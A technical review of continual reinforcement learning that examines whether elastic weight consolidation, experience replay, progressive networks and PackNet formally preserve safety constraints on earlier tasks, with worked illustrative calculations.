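# Continual reinforcement learning and whether its methods formally preserve safety on earlier tasks

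## Sequential tasks, forgetting, and what preserving safety would mean

In continual reinforcement learning, a single agent learns a series of tasks and is meant to stay competent at the earlier ones. The agent may control a robot arm, a vehicle or a video game character. Training on a new task often makes the agent worse at earlier ones, and most researchers measure this by the loss of reward. But an agent can keep nearly all of its reward on an earlier task and still begin to do something dangerous, so a proof of safety needs its own definitions.

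### States, policies, rewards and costs

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) and a reward function r(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function gives the reward for taking that action in that state. In a small grid with a few holes, for example, the squares are the states and the four moves are the actions. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends at the goal, in a hole or when time runs out.

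A policy, π(a | s), assigns a probability to each action a in each state s. It is usually a neural network with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Some systems sample actions from these probabilities, while under greedy deployment the agent always takes the most probable action. The network's usual output layer gives every action a probability above zero, so sampling can select an unsafe action even when a safe one is most probable.

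The return is the discounted sum of the agent's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value V(π, s) is the average return of policy π from state s. The only aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find a policy with a high value.

In this set-up, an agent that falls into a hole and an agent that wanders until time runs out both collect 0, so the reward does not distinguish a fall from other failures. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore mostly use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. The expected total cost C(π, s), computed like the value but from costs, must stay at or below d. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then, ignoring discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a fall, and a limit of 0.01 allows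 one fall per hundred episodes on average. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### One task after another

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as one stationary Markov decision process, meaning its transitions and rewards do not change with time. A continual problem is a stream of such tasks. From one task to the next, the holes or the goal may move, or a robot may lose a leg. An earlier task on which safety is at stake is called the source task, and the later task to which training adapts the policy is called the downstream task.

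The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) attribute it to the fact that, without a countermeasure, training on a new task changes the same weights that were optimal for the old ones. A network whose weights never changed would avoid forgetting, but it could not learn anything new. The literature calls this tension between keeping old abilities (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) add scalability as a third demand. With unlimited memory, one could avoid forgetting by training a separate network for every task, but they reject this as contrary to the purpose of continual learning.

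Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent should stay good at everything it ever learned. They give the example of someone who played tennis when young and plays it badly decades later for lack of practice. Such forgetting seems acceptable for skills but is harder to accept for safety, at least where the old conditions can return. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, imagine a Mars rover that drives back onto terrain it has crossed before. If the rover has only become slow there, it can practise, but if it has lost the habit of avoiding steep slopes, it could tip over while relearning it.

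Preservation is much easier when the agent can tell which task it is in, because one network can then behave differently in the same state depending on the task. An input that identifies the task is called a task label. Pan and colleagues distinguish settings in which the agent has this information at evaluation from settings in which it does not.

Pan and colleagues sort continual reinforcement learning methods into four families by the kind of knowledge they store or transfer: the policy, past experience, a model of the environment's dynamics, or the reward. They divide the policy-focused family into reuse, decomposition and merging, with progressive networks under decomposition and elastic weight consolidation under merging. The experience-focused family covers direct and generative replay. Zuffer and colleagues repeat an older list of three remedies for forgetting: adding neural resources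 for new knowledge, using representations that do not overlap, and refreshing old knowledge alongside the new.

### A 2% loss that is also a 2% hazard

Benchmarks turn forgetting into a number. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, p(i, j) is the agent's score on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is a success rate or a normalised return. For a sequence of N tasks, forgetting on task i is

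FG(i) = max(p(i, i) − p(N, i), 0),

the score just after learning the task minus the score at the end of the whole sequence, with gains counted as zero. The average over all tasks but the last is the forgetting of the method. Backward transfer is a close relative: it averages the signed differences p(N, i) − p(i, i), so that a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another. The reference point also varies, since some benchmarks compare with the best score so far and not with the score at the end of training on the task.

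Suppose a policy reached the goal in 100% of source episodes, but after training on a new task it reaches the goal in 98% and falls into a hole in the other 2%. Its forgetting is 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, and few people would call it catastrophic. But the violation rate has risen from zero to 2%, or 200 falls in 10,000 episodes. Averaging across tasks makes the change even harder to notice. If forgetting is averaged over the first ten of eleven tasks and the other nine lost nothing, the method's forgetting is only 0.002.

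It is just as easy to build an agent that forgets a task completely but stays safe on it. An agent that never leaves its starting square has a perfect safety record because it never falls, but the usual measure counts the task as forgotten because the agent never reaches the goal. Neither forgetting nor safety can be inferred from the other, so a benchmark that reports only forgetting doesn't measure safety. Pan and colleagues compare seven benchmarks by their metrics, including average performance, forgetting and transfer, but their comparison includes no measure of cost or violations.

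A method may try to preserve average reward, behaviour on stored states, or parameter values. Methods that preserve behaviour keep a sample of old states and train the new policy to act in them much as the old one did. A fourth target is source-task safety, which means that the updated policy still meets the source task's safety requirement when run on that task. Staying close to the old policy on the other three measures does not guarantee source-task safety.

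A small change in a policy can make it unsafe. Suppose that on a square beside a hole, the old policy gives probability 0.51 to the safe move and 0.49 to the fatal one. Under greedy deployment the agent always takes the more probable move, so it is safe. If an update shifts 0.02 of probability to the fatal move, the agent falls every time it stands on that square. By most measures of distance the policy's behaviour has barely changed, and its parameters may have moved very little too. A check on stored states will miss even this small shift if the square is not among them. Large parameter changes, however, can be harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network together with their connections changes many parameters but leaves every output the same.

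### A formal definition of the goal

Coursey and colleagues, a group at Vanderbilt University, wrote the missing requirement into a definition in April 2026. They treat the stream of tasks as a non-stationary constrained Markov decision process, in which transitions, rewards, costs and cost limits may all differ from task to task. Write Vₖ and Cₖ for value and expected cost in task k, dₖ for that task's cost limit, πₖ for the best policy obtained when the agent trained on task k, and ε for the tolerance to forgetting. While the agent trains on the current task, the aim is the policy π with the highest value on that task, subject to two conditions:

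- Vₖ(π, s) ≥ Vₖ(πₖ, s) − ε, for every state s and every past task k
- Cₖ(π, s) ≤ dₖ, for every state s and every task k, past or current

The first condition is the usual tolerance for forgetting. The second requires the policy to keep meeting the cost limits of earlier tasks, so a policy that meets the current limits but breaks the old ones does not qualify. If there are several costs, the second condition applies to each.

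Both conditions must hold for every state, which is stricter than a benchmark average. In the grid example, the agent falls in 2% of episodes and scores 0.98 on the benchmark wherever the falls happen, but their location affects whether it meets the conditions. If the agent has a 2% chance of falling from every start, its value drops by 0.02 everywhere. The first condition then holds at ε = 0.05, and only a cost limit below 0.02 rules the policy out. If instead the agent always falls from one start, which comes up in 2% of episodes, its value from that start drops from 1 to 0 and the first condition fails.

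This definition states a goal but gives no procedure for finding such a policy and no proof that one exists, and sometimes none does. Suppose a square has a hole to its left in the source task and a hole to its right in the downstream task, and left and right are the only moves. Without a task label, the policy has to choose moves from that square the same way in both tasks, so it risks a fall in at least one of them. No algorithm can then satisfy the definition at a cost limit of zero. A task label removes the conflict. The condition on old costs is also hard to check, because it concerns how the new policy would perform in the old task, and measuring that requires either a model of the old task or fresh runs in it.

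Coursey and colleagues tested eight algorithms on three simulated robot benchmarks and concluded that current approaches do not solve the problem. They do not claim to have met the definition, even under fairly generous assumptions: task changes were abrupt and known to the agent, and the constraints were soft, limiting only expected cost. They note that hard constraints would make it essential never to forget safety-critical behaviour, and they leave that case open.

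### Grades of guarantee

A formal guarantee is a theorem that the safety property holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. Such theorems vary a good deal in strength.

The weakest common form of safety constraint bounds expected cost. According to the abstract of *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a limit on the cost of a whole trajectory does not directly prevent an unsafe individual decision. The problem is worse when conditions change, since the same action can carry different risks in different contexts. In theory, setting the limit to zero closes the gap, because non-negative costs average zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, most algorithms estimate costs from samples, which cannot distinguish an expected cost of zero from a very small one.

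The alternative is to apply the requirement to individual decisions. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), which proposes a certificate on the policy's parameters, does this for greedy policies. It counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe, and a policy is safe if its most probable action is safe in every such state. Because this definition involves no averaging, a policy that fails in even one safety-critical state is not safe.

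Theorems also differ in whether their guarantees are deterministic or probabilistic. The probability can be the chance that the agent violates a constraint when it runs, or the chance that the theorem's conclusion is wrong because the data behind it were unrepresentative by chance. The statement "with 99% confidence, the agent violates the constraint in at most 1% of episodes" includes both. It also matters whether a violation probability applies per step or per episode. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of a violation, an episode of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

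In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, Tomashevskiy (2026) surveys eleven methods that try to stay safe while conditions change. He finds that all but two give only soft guarantees, which allow some violation, and his tables list even those two as "probabilistic per state". One of the eleven defines safety only as a new policy performing better than the last, with no separate cost function. The survey expressly leaves out catastrophic forgetting. Its guarantees concern safety as the agent meets new conditions, so they cannot simply be treated as guarantees about tasks the agent has left behind.

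Tomashevskiy argues that hard guarantees are scarce because they require knowing which states and actions are safe for as long as the agent operates, and what is safe changes. For example, a 40 mph speed limit that suits the test track may be dangerous on a motorway or off-road. This is a real difficulty for future tasks, but probably a smaller one for a source task, which lies in the past and whose hazards someone may already have written down. Anisimov and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that engineers can often list forbidden actions even without knowing the transition probabilities.

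Assurance of safety can come after an update, from an a posteriori check of the new policy, or before it, from an a priori guarantee that covers every permitted update and makes re-testing unnecessary. Checking by experiment takes many episodes if violations are rare. Coursey and colleagues average their forgetting measure over 20 episodes, which is reasonable for reward, but a policy that falls in 2% of episodes has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 without a fall. To be 95% confident that the violation rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes with no violation, and has to start again after the next update. An a posteriori check can also be a proof, for instance when someone works through every safety-critical square of a small grid, and such a proof is as good as any other for the policy it covers. But the check may fail after the computation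 for training has already been used.

A guarantee may cover the policy alone or the policy together with a runtime filter, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions as the agent proposes them. Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter leaves the adapted policy uncertified and may hide the forgetting of safe behaviour rather than prevent it. They are right, but this may not matter to an operator who never switches the filter off, because the policy and filter together determine what the agent does. The objection is stronger when the filter depends on a model of the environment that can go out of date, or when someone might deploy the policy without the filter.

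We therefore need to know five things about any method that is supposed to preserve safety. The first is what it retains: reward, behaviour, parameters or safety itself. The second is whether it retains this on all states, the safety-critical ones, or only the stored ones. The third is how many tasks the assurance covers. If each update may be 0.02 worse than the policy just before it, ten updates may add up to a loss of 0.2. Coursey and colleagues avoid this by always comparing with the policy from the end of the original training. The fourth is which assumptions the result needs. A method may need a task label, a model of the environment or a list of unsafe actions. Most of the methods in Tomashevskiy's survey need some function in the problem to have a bounded slope, which he considers a strong assumption that limits them to slow change. The fifth is whether the evidence is a theorem about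 every permitted update, a statistical bound from test runs, or a set of successful experiments.

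## Elastic weight consolidation and experience replay

Two early remedies for forgetting are still standard baselines in continual reinforcement learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps a network's parameters near the values they had after the source task, and constrains the parameters most important to that task more strongly. Experience replay stores old experience and mixes it into later training. Neither method comes with a theorem about safety on the source task.

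### A spring on every weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the fact that many parameter settings give a large network the same performance. Some setting that works for a new task B therefore probably lies close to θ*, the setting that training found for the old task A. The difficulty is finding it without the data from task A.

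They treat training as a search for the most probable parameters given the data. If the data from the two tasks are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is minus the ordinary training loss on task B, and the last does not depend on θ. Everything the network needs to remember about task A is therefore in the middle term, the posterior distribution p(θ | A), which describes how plausible each parameter setting is after task A. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian bell curve centred on θ*, a step known as the Laplace approximation. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so

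log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The number Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for parameter i. For a policy, it is the average of (∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)² over sampled states and actions, so it is large when a small change in that parameter changes the action probabilities a lot. Substituting the approximation, switching signs and adding an adjustable strength λ gives the EWC loss:

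L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer.

The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, so it ignores the combined effect of weights that move together. Suppose 100 weights contribute equally to one output and each moves by a small amount d in the same direction. The output shifts by 100d, so the full quadratic penalty is proportional to (100d)² = 10,000d². The diagonal version adds 100 separate penalties of d² to get 100d², a hundredth of the full penalty.

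Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on Atari games, using ten random sets of ten games and four random seeds for each set. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, while the agent with EWC learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separately trained networks. Besides the EWC penalty, the agent also relied on a module for recognising the current game, some parameters reserved for each game, and a separate short-term replay buffer for each game.

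### How far a reward can pull a weight

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Take a policy with a single weight, and suppose it is safe on the source task as long as the weight stays within 0.3 of θ*. Suppose also that the downstream reward rises at a constant rate g as the weight increases, so that L_B(θ) = −gθ. The EWC loss is lowest where the pull of the reward balances the spring:

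g = λF (θ − θ*), so θ − θ* = g / (λF).

With λF = 10, a pull of g = 2 moves the weight by 0.2, and the policy stays safe. A pull of g = 4 moves it by 0.4, and the policy becomes unsafe. Doubling λ would make the second update safe too, but a pull above 6 would still move the weight past the safety margin, and every finite λ has such a limit.

If someone could prove that the slope of the downstream loss never exceeds G, and that every policy within a distance m of θ* is safe, then any λF above G/m would guarantee that the best weight stays within that distance. EWC provides neither G nor m. In a real network, the proof would also have to cover all the weights jointly, including those with a Fisher value of zero, for which no λ is large enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the penalty a "soft, quadratic constraint". A hard limit on how far the weights may move would remove the need for G,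 but someone would still have to prove that every policy within the limit is safe.

Longer task sequences bring a choice between two versions of EWC. The original version stores a Fisher matrix and an old parameter setting for every task, so its memory use grows. *Progress & Compress*, a method that uses EWC to consolidate the network after each task, introduced an online version that keeps only one running total. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write its update as

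F_total ← γ F_total + F_new,

where a γ below 1 gradually weakens old penalties. At γ = 0.9, the source task's share has fallen to 35% of its original strength after ten more tasks, and at γ = 0.5 it has fallen to 0.1%. The online version also attaches its springs to the latest parameters, not to those from the source task, so small movements can add up. In the one-weight example, suppose two downstream tasks each pull with g = 2, every task has the same Fisher value, and γ = 0.5. The first task moves the weight by 0.2. The second moves it by a further 2/15, or about 0.13, which takes it past the margin of 0.3. The original version would leave the weight at 0.2, because one of its springs still pulls towards the source-task value.

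The original version has the opposite problem, since its penalties accumulate and leave less and less room to learn. *NORACL* (2026) derives that, in a simplified network of fixed size trained with EWC, the proportion of new-task information the network can store shrinks as a power law in the number of tasks.

Other methods measure each parameter's importance differently. Synaptic Intelligence, for example, tracks how much each parameter contributes to reducing the loss during training. It uses the result in the same kind of quadratic penalty as elastic weight consolidation, so a large enough gradient from a new task can overcome it too.

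### Confident actions and unvisited states

EWC can protect a safe action least when the policy has become very sure of it. The next calculation, like the earlier one, is an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose a source-task state has one safe and one unsafe action, and the policy's only parameter is the logit difference z, the network's raw score for the safe action minus its score for the unsafe one. The policy chooses the safe action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the Fisher value of z is p(1 − p). Under greedy deployment, the policy switches to the unsafe action when z falls to zero, so the margin is z itself. A constant pull toward the unsafe action causes this switch if it exceeds λ times the Fisher value times this margin.

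| Probability of the safe action | Fisher value | Logit margin | Constant pull needed to flip the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.097λ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.007λ |

The more certain policy has a margin 17 times as wide, but the coefficient of its EWC penalty is only 1/240 as large. A gradient from the new task about 1/14 as large is therefore enough to change its choice.

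This comparison assumes a pull that does not depend on the policy's confidence, such as pressure from training in other states that share the same weight. If the pull comes only from extra reward for the unsafe action in the same state, the policy gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p), so the pull starts out weak for a confident policy. The extra reward needed to flip the choice is then about 0.39λ at p = 0.6 and 0.37λ at p = 0.999, so even in this case near-certainty about the safe action provides no additional protection.

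*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) finds the same weakness in classification networks. Computing importance from the correct labels makes it proportional to the squared gap between the predicted probability and 1. In the two-action example, that squared gap would be 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.000001 at p = 0.999. The problem arises often because EWC calculates importance at the end of training, when networks tend to be confident.

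The proposed remedy reverses the sign of the logits when computing importance. In the two-action example, the values become 0.36 and 0.998, so the confident choice is now protected more strongly. In a test on a sequence of four vision-and-language tasks, ordinary EWC had lost 91% of the accuracy gained by training on the second task by the end of the last task, while the corrected version had lost 27%. This is a large improvement, but the test involved classification, not reinforcement learning, and the corrected penalty is still finite.

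A more basic gap is that states missing from the data used to compute the Fisher values contribute nothing to them. If a weight affects only the choice on one square beside a hole, and the sample does not include that square, the weight's Fisher value is zero and the penalty does nothing to keep it from changing. In practice most weights affect many states, which gives the missing square some accidental protection. But a well-trained policy avoids hazards, so a sample of its own behaviour may contain very few of the states where a mistake would be dangerous.

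Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found direct evidence that EWC misjudges which weights are unimportant. They trained an agent on the game Breakout and added random noise to its weights. Noise confined to directions that the Fisher estimate marked as irrelevant should not have affected the score, but it did as much damage as noise that was scaled to each weight's estimated tolerance and so also reached the important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident that certain parameters are unimportant, and that this is probably its chief limitation.

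### Replay and behaviour cloning

Replay trains the network on old experience, so it does not need to estimate which weights matter. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely cited version called CLEAR. Its network outputs a policy and an estimate of the current state's value. In the standard set-up, half of the training data is new and half comes from a buffer of past experience. The buffer stores short stretches of play with the observations, actions and rewards, along with the action probabilities and value estimates that the network produced at the time. Once the buffer is full, reservoir sampling keeps it a uniform random sample of all past experience. CLEAR does not need task labels or information about when tasks change.

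Old experience reflects the choices of an old policy, μ, rather than the current policy, π. CLEAR corrects for this with V-trace, an algorithm that weights each recorded step by the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s), up to a cap. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would take it with probability 0.1, the step gets a weight of 0.2.

Two further loss terms apply only to replayed data. One penalises differences between the old and new value estimates. The other, behaviour cloning, penalises differences between the old and new action probabilities:

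L_cloning = Σₐ μ(a | s) log( μ(a | s) / π(a | s) ).

Behaviour cloning comes closest to preserving safe behaviour, since it compares actions directly. But its loss does not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. Suppose the old policy gave a fatal action a probability of 0.001 and the new policy gives it 0.01. The risk is ten times greater, but the cloning loss is only about 0.007, and Rolnick and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.01 before adding it to the other loss terms. A modest gain in reward on later tasks could easily outweigh it.

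The old policies recorded in the buffer may themselves have been unsafe. A uniform sample of all past experience includes early training, when the agent still made dangerous mistakes, and cloning pulls the current policy towards that behaviour too. Rolnick and colleagues expect this to matter less over time as better policies make up more of the buffer. Early failures can even be useful, because they record the consequences of dangerous actions that a trained agent never takes. But the buffer mixes behaviour from many policies, rather than recording one that someone has checked and found safe.

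CLEAR performed well on reward. Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a 3D maze environment, repeating the tasks in a cycle, and ran each experiment three times. On a puzzle with keys and doors, a network trained on that task alone averaged a reward of 19.9 over training. Ordinary sequential training averaged 10.9, CLEAR 18.1, and CLEAR without its cloning losses 16.6. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress and much better than EWC. CLEAR still worked, with some forgetting, when its buffer held only one in 200 experiences, but even that buffer held 5 million frames. *ARROW* (2026), which works with about 524,000 stored observations, points out that researchers have validated CLEAR only with buffers roughly 10 to 900 times as large.

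Policy distillation, which is closely related to behaviour cloning, trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. Researchers have used it to combine several single-game networks into one that plays all the games. As with cloning, the imitation can be accurate on the states used for training and wrong elsewhere.

### What the buffer misses and what it can prove

Suppose the agent meets a particular hazardous state in one out of every 10,000 steps on the source task. The chance that a buffer of 10,000 independently sampled steps contains no example of it is

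(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

About 30,000 samples would reduce the chance of missing the state to 5%. If the same buffer of 10,000 is split equally among ten tasks, only 1,000 samples come from the source task, and that chance rises to about 90%. Stored steps are also not usually independent. CLEAR keeps or discards each stretch of play as a whole, so if the agent tends to spend several consecutive steps near the hazard, the buffer will mostly contain either all of those steps or none of them. This makes it more likely that the buffer has no steps near the hazard at all.

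Stored data can still support a statistical guarantee if engineers hold some of it out for testing. CLEAR does not include such a test, but an engineer could record 3,000 complete, independent episodes of the old policy on the source task before downstream training and keep them out of all later training. After the update, the engineer would check whether the new policy chooses the same action as the old one in every recorded state.

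If both policies are greedy and the source task has not changed, the new policy produces the same episode as the old one until they first disagree, so it cannot cause a new violation before that point. If the engineer finds no disagreement in 3,000 episodes, then with 95% confidence the new policy departs from the old one in fewer than one episode in a thousand, and its violation rate can exceed the old policy's by at most that much. The engineer gets this result without running anything in the old environment.

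This test is strict enough to fail updates that change only harmless actions. An engineer with a list of unsafe actions might instead check only that the new policy chooses a safe action in each recorded state. But after a single harmless change of action, the new policy may reach states that were never recorded, and this check doesn't cover its behavior there.

Neither check can show that the violation rate is zero or that the policy is safe from every starting state. Episodes used for rehearsal cannot also serve as test data, since good results on them may only mean that the policy has fitted those episodes. The same problem arises if the engineer keeps retraining until the policy passes. As with any a posteriori check, the engineer also has to repeat the test after every update.

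### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have given conflicting results on how well EWC works in reinforcement learning. Nolle and colleagues trained a simulated car on four parking tasks in turn (perpendicular, 25-degree, 50-degree and parallel spaces), with 500,000 steps on each. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, backward transfer was −0.904, meaning that the success rate on earlier tasks fell by about 90 percentage points on average. Adding EWC improved this only to between −0.820 and −0.764, depending on the settings. Agents trained on a mix of all four tasks did about as well on each task as agents trained on it alone, so the network had enough capacity for all four.

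An earlier paper from the same group, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), also found that EWC reduced forgetting without preserving performance, and that tuning did not help much. It warns against extrapolating from successes in supervised learning, because studies that test methods in both settings tend to find more forgetting in reinforcement learning.

By contrast, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) found in *MEAL* that EWC nearly eliminated forgetting on cooperative cooking tasks, in which agents deliver soup in a series of small grid kitchens. They scale the score so that 1 is the best a single agent could do alone. In the easiest kitchens, ordinary sequential training ended with an average score of 0.05 and forgetting of 0.70. EWC scored 1.00 with forgetting of 0.02, and its online version scored 1.61 with no measurable forgetting. Even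 in the hardest kitchens, forgetting under either version was at most 0.02. EWC did make learning slower, with forward transfer of −0.58 in the easiest kitchens, compared with −0.32 for ordinary sequential training and −0.21 for online EWC.

The tasks, networks and measures of forgetting all differ, so it is hard to say why the results vary so much. The strength of the penalty, λ, may be part of the reason. Nolle and colleagues report values from 0.5 to 10, while Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 on Atari, although the effect of a given λ can depend on the loss. In the parking experiment, raising λ to 10 did not reduce forgetting further and halved the already small forward transfer. Because EWC depends this much on λ, it needs to be checked again on each new sequence of tasks.

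The parking experiment also shows how replay can fail. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which had a replay buffer of 1 million steps, could still park perpendicularly well after PPO had lost the skill. Its performance began to drop around step 1.25 million, as new data replaced old data in the buffer. By step 1.5 million, the buffer would have held no perpendicular-parking data. Reservoir sampling would have avoided this sudden loss, though each task's share of the buffer would still have shrunk as new tasks arrived.

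An episode in this experiment can end with the car parked, a crash or a timeout, but Nolle and colleagues report only success rates, which don't distinguish crashes from timeouts. The cooking benchmark counts soup deliveries and does not measure hazards. Coursey and colleagues did measure safety when they tested EWC and a safety-oriented variant, Safe EWC, on simulated robots, as did Anisimov and colleagues when they tested EWC on small grid worlds.

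Replay methods also differ in what they preserve about a stored state. *Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work mostly cloned only the policy, because constraining the value estimates as well had reduced performance. The paper adapts replay to deep Q-networks, which have no separate policy, by storing old action values and penalising changes to them. Its method collects samples throughout training and regularly refreshes the stored values for the current task. The paper tests the method on two simple arcade games and a set of grid-like rooms, repeating each sequence of five tasks several times with ten random seeds, and reports less forgetting than with EWC and other baselines.

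With this design, an agent can switch from a safe action to an unsafe one without incurring a penalty, a problem that the reward results do not reveal. Each stored sample contains a state, one action and the value of that action. Suppose the safe action has a stored value of 0.9 and the unsafe action, which is not in the buffer, had a value of 0.2. If downstream training raises the unsafe action's value to 0.95 and leaves the safe action's value at 0.9, the penalty is zero, but the greedy agent now takes the unsafe action. Storing the values of all actions would fix this problem for the states in the buffer.

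Poole and colleagues also introduce worst transfer, the agent's lowest score on one task while it trains on another. An agent can perform badly on an old task halfway through training and recover by the end, and the usual forgetting score would not show this. The temporary drop matters if the agent may have to return to the old task before training has finished.

Replay does not always improve overall results. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a language model on a sequence of algorithmic reasoning tasks. Replaying answers from earlier versions of the model raised backward transfer slightly, from +1.6 to +2.3 percentage points, but lowered the final average score from 49.9% to 47.5%. Replay did produce a gain when the current model wrote new answers to the old prompts. This method requires scoring the new answers, which is easy when a language model's answers can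 be checked automatically. A robot would have to try its new actions in the old environment or a simulation of it.

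## Progressive networks and PackNet: keeping old parameters unchanged

Elastic weight consolidation and replay leave every weight free to change, so neither can guarantee that the old policy stays the same. Other methods freeze the parameters that the old policy uses. This prevents forgetting completely, and any existing proof that the old policy is safe still holds after any amount of later training. However, the agent must select the right parameters for its current task, which usually requires a task label.

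### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, begin with an ordinary network, which they call a column, and train it on the first task. They then freeze it and add a second column with random weights for the second task. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and, through side connections, from the same level of every older column. Layer i of column k computes

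h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) h(k, i−1) + Σⱼ U(k, j, i) h(j, i−1) ), summed over the older columns j < k.

Here h is a layer's output, W holds the new column's own weights, U holds the side connections and f is a fixed non-linear function. Training on task k changes only the W and U of column k. The side connections run only from old columns to new ones, so a new column cannot affect the output of an old one.

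The new column can reuse old features, such as a detector for a moving ball, or ignore them. Rusu and colleagues measured average scores during training as a percentage of those of a network trained from scratch. On variants of Pong, two-column networks scored 209% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 181%. On a set of Atari games, the two methods were about equal, at 132% and 133%, but fine-tuning overwrites the old policy.

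The disadvantage is that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. If the side connections between each pair of columns have as many parameters as a column, ten tasks need 55 times as many parameters as one task, and twenty tasks need 210 times as many. Rusu and colleagues found that the networks used a smaller share of this capacity as columns were added, so pruning could probably remove many of the parameters.

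*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) introduces CompoNet, which reduces parameter growth by connecting policies only at their outputs. CompoNet adds a module for each task and freezes the older ones. The new module receives the current state and the actions that the older policies propose, blends the proposals, and adds its own correction. The number of parameters then grows only in proportion to the number of tasks.

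A new module that builds on a safe policy can still be unsafe, because its correction can override the actions the older policies propose. In one test, Malagón and colleagues gave a new module five older policies that acted at random, and the correction soon determined the module's output entirely. This helps when the old policies are useless, but it also allows a module to override a safe action, so freezing the old parameters protects safety only on the source task.

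### Packing several tasks into one network

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, keep the network the same size. They developed the method for image classification, and others later applied it to reinforcement learning. After training on a task, the method sets the smallest weights in each layer (typically 50% or 75%) to zero, retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy, and then freezes them. Training on the next task changes only the weights that were set to zero, but the network can still use the frozen ones. A stored mask records which weights each task uses, so that weights trained later are switched off when the network runs the first task.

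Mallya and Lazebnik calculate the capacity of an image network with about 134 million weights, pruned by 50% after the first task and by 75% after each later one. The table gives their figures for three tasks and extends them to the tenth.

| Task | Free weights before (millions) | Weights the task keeps (millions) | Free weights after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 67 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
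| 3 | 50.3 | 12.6 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

In PackNet, later tasks have fewer free parameters to learn with. The error rate on a car-recognition task was 16.0% when it was the first task added to the pruned network, 18.3% when it was the second and 19.9% when it was the third. Performance on the earlier tasks did not fall. A shortage of capacity therefore harms new tasks but leaves old behaviour unchanged, which is preferable for source-task safety.

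### The inherited guarantee

Suppose someone has proved a policy safe on the source task, and the expanded network gives exactly the old action probabilities in every state whenever the label indicates that task. The same policy in the same task produces the same distribution of episodes, so the expected cost and the probability of a violation don't change. If the most probable action was safe in every safety-critical state, it still is.

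This is an a priori guarantee because it covers every later update in advance. It does not weaken as tasks accumulate. It applies to both greedy and sampled actions, and to both discrete and continuous states, if the original proof did.

The argument is simple and applies equally well to a saved copy of the old network. Unlike a saved copy, progressive networks and CompoNet reuse old knowledge, and PackNet also saves memory. Mallya and Lazebnik used PackNet to fit four tasks into 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. The saving hardly matters for many robot policies, because their networks are small. A policy network with 12 inputs and four layers of 256 units has about 200,000 parameters, so twenty copies take about 16 MB.

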